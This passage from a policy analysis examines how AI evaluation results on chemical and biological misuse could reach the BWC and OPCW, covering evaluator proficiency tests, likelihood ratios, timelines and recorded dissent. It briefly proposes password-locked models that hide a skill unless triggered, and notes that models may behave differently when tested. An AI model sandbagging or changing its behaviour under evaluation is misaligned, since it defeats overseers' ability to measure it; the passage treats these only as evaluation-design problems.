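A simple version uses coins. A hundred laboratories are asked a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the laboratory tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. If 40 laboratories answer yes, about 25 of those answers came from the second toss. That leaves about 15 yeses among the 50 or so laboratories that answered truthfully, or about 30 per cent. Nobody can tell whether any single laboratory's yes was truthful. The method needs many contributors, and with only five AI companies the random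 error would be too large for the estimate to be useful.

### Findings from a few countries

CBW Events' reports on the August 2026 session record no delegation's view on AI test results, so any judgement about whether the rest of the world would accept such findings must be based on what delegations said about other subjects.

CBW Events reports that, in a discussion of verification, India suggested any arrangements should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". An institute that published results only about foreign models would not meet that standard. Russia pressed the meeting to consider its proposal on reporting overseas military laboratories. A government with such suspicions about foreign laboratories will probably not accept a foreign institute's test results without question, especially if the institute works with its own country's security services.

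The delegations also disagreed over the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary guide to codes of conduct for scientists, named after a Chinese city. The United States wanted to delete the sentence that mentions them. Iran proposed that the Working Group "take note" of the guidelines rather than "acknowledge" them. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events gives no reason for the American objection, which may have nothing to do with where the guidelines come from. The guidelines contain no accusations or secrets, but the delegations still spent negotiating time on which verb to use. A finding that one country's AI model helps people make weapons would be far more provocative.

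States could also refuse together. A week before the session, Iran and Russia announced that they would cooperate more closely in several forums, specifically mentioning the BWC. Either can block a decision alone under the consensus rule, but a shared objection is easier to sustain.

Wider participation is the most promising way to build trust in results. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has an advisory panel with members from 28 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, according to IISD, an institute that covers international negotiations. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The panel helps decide what the report covers and reviews the drafts, so its members can object before publication. A treaty body could similarly invite several governments to agree on an evaluation's questions and method before anyone knows the result.

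The example is limited because the United Kingdom commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. IISD's list of panel countries also does not include Russia, Iran or the United States, the three countries whose objections stood out in the August negotiations. A United Nations panel, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, might start with wider support.

Training would also help. Five governments and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. A similar fund could place scientists from countries without an AI institute in a team that runs evaluations. They could then explain the results, and any flaws in them, to their own governments.

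### Designated laboratories and AI evaluators

Chemists have long had to persuade rival governments to accept the same test result. A state accused of a chemical attack will not trust its accuser's laboratory to analyse the samples. The OPCW therefore has at least two designated laboratories analyse each sample it sends out. Designated laboratories have included ones in the United States, Russia, China and India.

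Laboratories join and stay in this network partly by doing well in proficiency tests. The organisers prepare samples whose contents only they know. Each laboratory reports which chemicals relevant to the treaty it has found, and loses marks if it misses one or reports one that is not there. It also needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. These requirements make it hard for a government to dismiss a rival's laboratory as incompetent, though it may still suspect the laboratory of bias.

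An equivalent test for AI evaluators would need models with known abilities. The organisers could copy an open-weight model and choose a harmless skill, such as playing an invented board game. They might train some copies to play well, leave others untrained, and train a few to play badly unless a prompt contains a password. Evaluators would then have to say which copies had the skill. An evaluator who guessed at random on six copies would get all six right only one time in 64.

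Evaluators would also need an agreed standard for their methods, which could require them to keep every prompt and answer, record the tools and the number of attempts, state their uncertainty and report any limits on access. Tests of the evaluators themselves would have to be frequent, because a team that was good at testing chatbots might be poor at testing agents. An organisation that rival governments accept would have to run these tests. The OPCW could perhaps do this for chemistry, but the BWC has no comparable organisation.

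This would usefully establish which evaluators are competent, but their conclusions would still be less firm than those of a chemical analysis. A given chemical is either in a sample or not, whereas an AI model's usefulness depends on the user, the task and what the user would otherwise use. A model can also behave differently when its inputs show that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with a chemical sample.

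The OPCW's forensics group is working on questions closer to an evaluator's. At its June 2025 meeting, Anders Nordgaard of Sweden's National Forensic Centre distinguished chemical questions, such as what a substance is, from forensic ones, such as whether two samples have the same origin. Forensic answers are often less certain, so he recommends expressing them as likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false.

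The same approach could help governments that distrust each other to use the same AI test result. Suppose a result is five times as likely if a model gives novices substantial help as if it does not. A government that had put the chance of substantial help at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by five to get 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent. A sceptical government that started at 1 per cent would end at about 5 per cent. The two governments would still disagree about the danger, but they could agree that the result should multiply their odds by five.

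To know that the ratio is five, evaluators would need results from many models known to give substantial help and many known not to, and no such collection exists. The OPCW's chemists have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they lack reference data on chemical warfare agents whose origin is certain. They want to build a database and are considering adding forensic questions to the proficiency test as an optional exercise.

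A subgroup of the forensics group proposed that the OPCW's staff, in consultation with the laboratories, should be responsible for interpreting and reporting forensic results. A similar approach would work well for AI. The evaluators would report what a model did under stated conditions, and the treaty's advisers would decide what it means for a prohibition. A company or national institute would then have less influence over the conclusion.

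The OPCW can divide a sample and send it to laboratories in two countries, but it cannot do this with a model that exists only on a company's servers. A network of qualified evaluators could start with open-weight models. Institutes in rival countries could then run the same tests on identical copies.

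## How a result could reach each body, and whether it would arrive in time

Somebody has to bring a sound result to a meeting before it can be of use to the treaties. The OPCW already has several routes for this. For the BWC, the only direct routes today are national papers and side events, and most other routes depend on the negotiations.

### The routes

Any State Party can submit a working paper to a meeting of its treaty. CBW Events reports that when the BWC Working Group opened its August 2026 session, it had received one working paper, from Iran, on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Governments choose their own subjects, so the United Kingdom could submit a summary of AISI's test results without permission. But other delegations would not have to discuss the paper, and some would treat it as the British position rather than evidence.

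Presenting a result at a side event requires even less permission. UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit held two side events during the August session, and the second featured RAND's index of biological AI tools. According to UNIDIR, both belong to a joint series of technical briefs on emerging technologies, which is the closest thing the BWC has to regular science briefings. But statements at side events have no formal standing, so delegates can ignore findings they dislike.

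At the OPCW, an evaluator could give an invited presentation to the Scientific Advisory Board, which meets in person at least once a year. Clapham and Hotchkiss describe outside experts as a regular source for the board's discussions. Presentation slots are scarce, however. At its 2024 session the board heard seven outside briefings, on subjects including nerve agents, drones and laboratory automation as well as machine learning (OPCW, 2024). The following year the Director-General told the board that AI remained a priority but encouraged it to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). The BWC has no science advisers who could invite an evaluator. Under the draft rules, an evaluator would most easily get a hearing from a temporary working group.

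The OPCW already has temporary working groups, but they are slow to start. The board recommended the one on AI in a report dated 31 May 2024. The group started seven months later and reported nearly two years after the recommendation. For the BWC, such groups are only proposed. CBW Events reports that voluntary contributions could help pay for them, so a donor could help a group on AI start sooner. Other governments might question the donor's motives, however.

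An assessment by the OPCW's own staff is probably the fastest official route. The Director-General met with AI experts on 22 and 23 April 2024, and the Secretariat's note on the meeting is dated 23 May. A similar note on the Rabat conference took about three months. The AI working group's first recommendation would allow staff to assess AI periodically, so they could include new evaluations without waiting for the board to meet. The BWC's support unit has too few people to make such assessments.

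### Two reports that already review the evidence

Treaty advisers could also draw on bodies that review AI research for governments in general. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members had been in place for only a few months when they presented their first report on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and include people from Iran, Russia and the United States, whose governments raised the most prominent objections in the BWC talks.

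The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors among the gaps in the evidence. It says studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The second claim has better support than the first, because the laboratory trial with novices left the effect of AI uncertain and did not test deployment. The report cites no study for the first claim, so an adviser could not trace it to a result and check it. Although the entry's heading includes "chemical", the text discusses only biology.

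The panel's mandate is a greater obstacle. The General Assembly limited it to non-military matters, and the panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. The panel therefore cannot examine how AI might help a state's secret weapons programme, the main thing both treaties forbid.

The panel could usefully provide a short brief on misuse by non-state actors, which would bear on governments' duties under Article IV of the BWC. It plans thematic briefs between its annual reports. The subjects it names include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but the list is open and the panel accepts new tasks from UN member states. Its members could easily deliver such a brief in person, because their work already takes them to Geneva. The United Nations expected more than 30 of them there on 6–7 July 2026 for talks on AI governance, six weeks before the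 BWC's negotiators met in the city.

The other candidate is the International AI Safety Report 2026, released on 3 February. It classes biological and chemical risks under malicious use, one of its three risk categories, and recommends capability evaluations alongside threat modelling and incident reporting, according to IISD. It has the advantage for treaty advisers of covering developers' precautions against biological misuse. But the results of the novice trial came out in the same month, almost certainly too late to be considered. If the next edition comes out a year later, it could cover the trial in early 2027.

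An adviser should not count these two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites the Safety Report several times. A government that distrusts the British-backed Safety Report may still accept the same evidence from the UN panel, but that would not make the evidence stronger.

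### One trial on two calendars

The novice trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The OPCW's board would have had limited interest in it because it was about biology, but its dates make it a good test of whether a result could reach each body in time.

The trial's results came too late for the AI working group to discuss. The OPCW dates the group's Shanghai meeting to 24–26 June, when the trial was still in progress. The group's last full meeting, on 16–18 September, came weeks after the trial ended. Its mandate expired on 31 December, before the results became public, and its report came out a month after they did. A group with a one-year mandate starting six months later could have discussed the results.

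The next opportunity was the board's session scheduled for 5–8 May 2026. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) shows that the Director-General responded to the board's report within five weeks, just before the Executive Council met on 9–12 July 2024. The table applies a similar pace to 2026. The BWC path is hypothetical and assumes that negotiators finish in December 2026, that the Review Conference creates the mechanism in 2027 and that the final rules resemble the draft.

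| Path | Earliest date | Step | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | May 2026 | The board hears about the trial | Somebody proposes a speaker, and the board makes room |
| OPCW | June 2026 | The board's session report includes it | The board's members |
| OPCW | July 2026 | The Executive Council receives the report with a response | The Director-General |
| BWC (hypothetical) | December 2026 | The Working Group adopts its recommendations | Every delegation, by consensus |
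| BWC (hypothetical) | 2027 | The Review Conference creates the mechanism, picks a theme that covers AI and appoints experts | States Parties, by consensus |
| BWC (hypothetical) | During 2028 | The Review Group discusses AI and considers the trial | States Parties approve the topic, and an expert raises the trial |
| BWC (hypothetical) | Late 2028 | The annual review reaches States Parties | The Review Group, by consensus |
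| BWC (hypothetical) | 2032 | The next Review Conference receives a five-year compilation | The Review Group |

Governments could have had an OPCW report covering the trial about five months after the trial was published, but under the BWC they would wait until late 2028, when the models in the trial would be more than three years old. An early Review Conference in 2027 might allow a first review by the end of that year, but the new experts would have very little time to write it.

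The OPCW dates depend on someone proposing the trial for the May session. Otherwise, the board's next major review of science would be its report for the next Review Conference. The last such report came out in February 2023, about three months before the conference on 15–19 May, according to the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). On a five-year cycle, the next report would come out in early 2028.

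A working paper could have brought the trial's results to BWC delegations in August 2026, two years sooner than the mechanism could have. But delegates would have received them without independent scientists' judgement of what they meant for the treaty.

Some of the delay would occur before a result reached the treaty bodies. About six months passed between the end of the trial and publication, slightly longer than the OPCW would then have needed. The researchers could have briefed the board privately before publishing, but early results can mislead. A report in July would probably have overstated the role of poor laboratory skill, because the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues did not appear until November. The board could correct this at its next session if somebody put the trial back on the agenda.

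### Fifteen months and seven weeks

The OPCW's AI working group took about 15 months from its first day to its report, and the best AI model can change many times in a similar period. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model spent at the top of the index was about seven weeks. If every leader had lasted that long, about nine models would have led in 15 months.

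This comparison makes the group look slower than it was, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last and the index does not measure skill with pathogens or toxic chemicals. But the total change over such a period is still large. The UN panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. It also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about four to 13 times as long in 15 months.

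For much of their work, advisers need to know about trends and can ignore individual models. Several years of steady improvement might change how inspectors are trained, but a model that leads for seven weeks will not. AISI's finding that models first produced feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024 is therefore more useful to an adviser than knowing which model wrote the best protocol last month.

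Advisers can see a trend only if somebody repeats the same test on successive models. This is easy with benchmarks, but the novice trial is a single measurement from the summer of 2025, and without another like it nobody can say how fast the benefit to novices in the laboratory is growing. So somebody has to collect the results for each model, even if the advisers read only a summary.

The reply is weakest when time to act is short. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on the day a 15-month study began, people could download an open-weight model with the same ability 7 to 11 months before the report appeared. A government that wanted to improve DNA screening before the open-weight model was released would need an earlier warning.

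Interim briefs could provide one. The AI working group published summaries of its meetings, but these took months. The summary of the June 2025 meeting is dated 24 September, and the OPCW dates the September summary 2 December. A short note from the staff could be quicker, as the one from April 2024 was. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP, 2024) published the report of its two-day simulation in Trieste within about three months, but it did not have to negotiate recommendations.

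Shorter documents would also reach more people. UNIDIR concludes from the experience of the UN Secretary-General's science board that advice has an effect only once somebody translates it for diplomats. A two-page brief on a new evaluation could state what changed since the last one, how certain the finding is and which of a government's duties it affects. Specialists could still read the 120-page report.

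A standing trigger would be a rule, agreed in advance, that certain results start a review without a new decision. Choosing those results would be difficult. If a company's announcement that its model might help novices make weapons were enough, reviews would have started several times since 2025, often over announcements made as a precaution. A better trigger might be two independent evaluators finding a similar gain on a task that resembles part of a weapons programme. For the CWC, it might be a widely available tool finding a feasible route to a warfare agent that uses no scheduled chemicals.

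The OPCW's Director-General could probably adopt such a rule for reviews by his own staff. The BWC's States Parties would have to negotiate one, and under the October draft a single objection could still stop the resulting temporary group. Even without an objection, the group would normally have to give 60 days' notice of its first meeting, which is slightly longer than the median leader stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

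### What the advice could change

How much a delay matters depends on what governments would do with the advice. The OPCW's experience with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and sedatives, shows how slowly governments can act together on science. They disagreed over whether the CWC's exception for law enforcement allowed police to spray these chemicals to subdue people. In 2002 Russian forces used such chemicals in an aerosol to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre, and more than 120 hostages died.

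In December 2021, the CWC's States Parties decided that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with the treaty's law enforcement exception. The board had studied the subject for years. Scientists could show that an incapacitating dose may be close to a lethal one and that nobody can control how much each person in a room inhales, but governments still had to decide what this meant for the law. They also knew about the deaths in Moscow, so it is hard to tell how much the board's advice contributed. The advice gave supporters of the decision a technical basis, but the evidence does not show that it changed any government's position. In the same decision, the States Parties asked the board to keep considering these chemicals in its reviews of science.

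Advice had a clearer role in the smaller matter of how to report the production of ricin, a toxin from castor beans. States Parties told the Director-General to ask the board for advice, and took that advice into account in their decision. An AI evaluation would probably have more influence if it also answered a narrow question that States Parties had already asked.

Nineteen years passed between the Moscow siege and the decision, so receiving the scientific evidence a few months earlier would have made little difference. Other responses can happen much faster because they do not need a collective decision. The OPCW's staff can change what inspectors are taught or warn a software vendor, and a national authority can tighten its checks on suppliers. If a result reaches them a year late, it may describe a problem they could have prevented.

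### Consensus and recorded dissent

The CWC's States Parties adopted the 2021 decision by a vote. BWC Review Conferences work by consensus, so a single government could have blocked a similar understanding there, and could also block one about AI, however good the evidence was.

Consensus among the scientists themselves causes a different problem. AI evaluations often produce uncertain results, and a committee may agree on them only by using wording so vague that governments learn very little from it. On the novice trial, one expert might rightly stress that AI gave no clear advantage on the main outcome, while another might just as rightly stress that some benefit was more likely than not. Governments would learn more from a report that gave both views and the reasons for them than from a compromise that stated neither.

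Speakers at UNIDIR's August event, some with experience of existing advisory bodies, thought that openly recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful. The UN panel has a looser rule, under which its report reflects broad agreement and no member has to endorse every point. This may have helped 40 people from very different countries finish a report within months, but readers cannot tell which members doubted which finding.

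The October draft for the BWC requires consensus on each report, even one that records minority views, so an expert who disliked a finding about AI could block the report after the others had offered to include a dissent. Letting experts add a dissent but not stop publication would protect the advice better. Experts should also have to give scientific reasons for a dissent, because otherwise governments may learn only which countries' experts disagreed.
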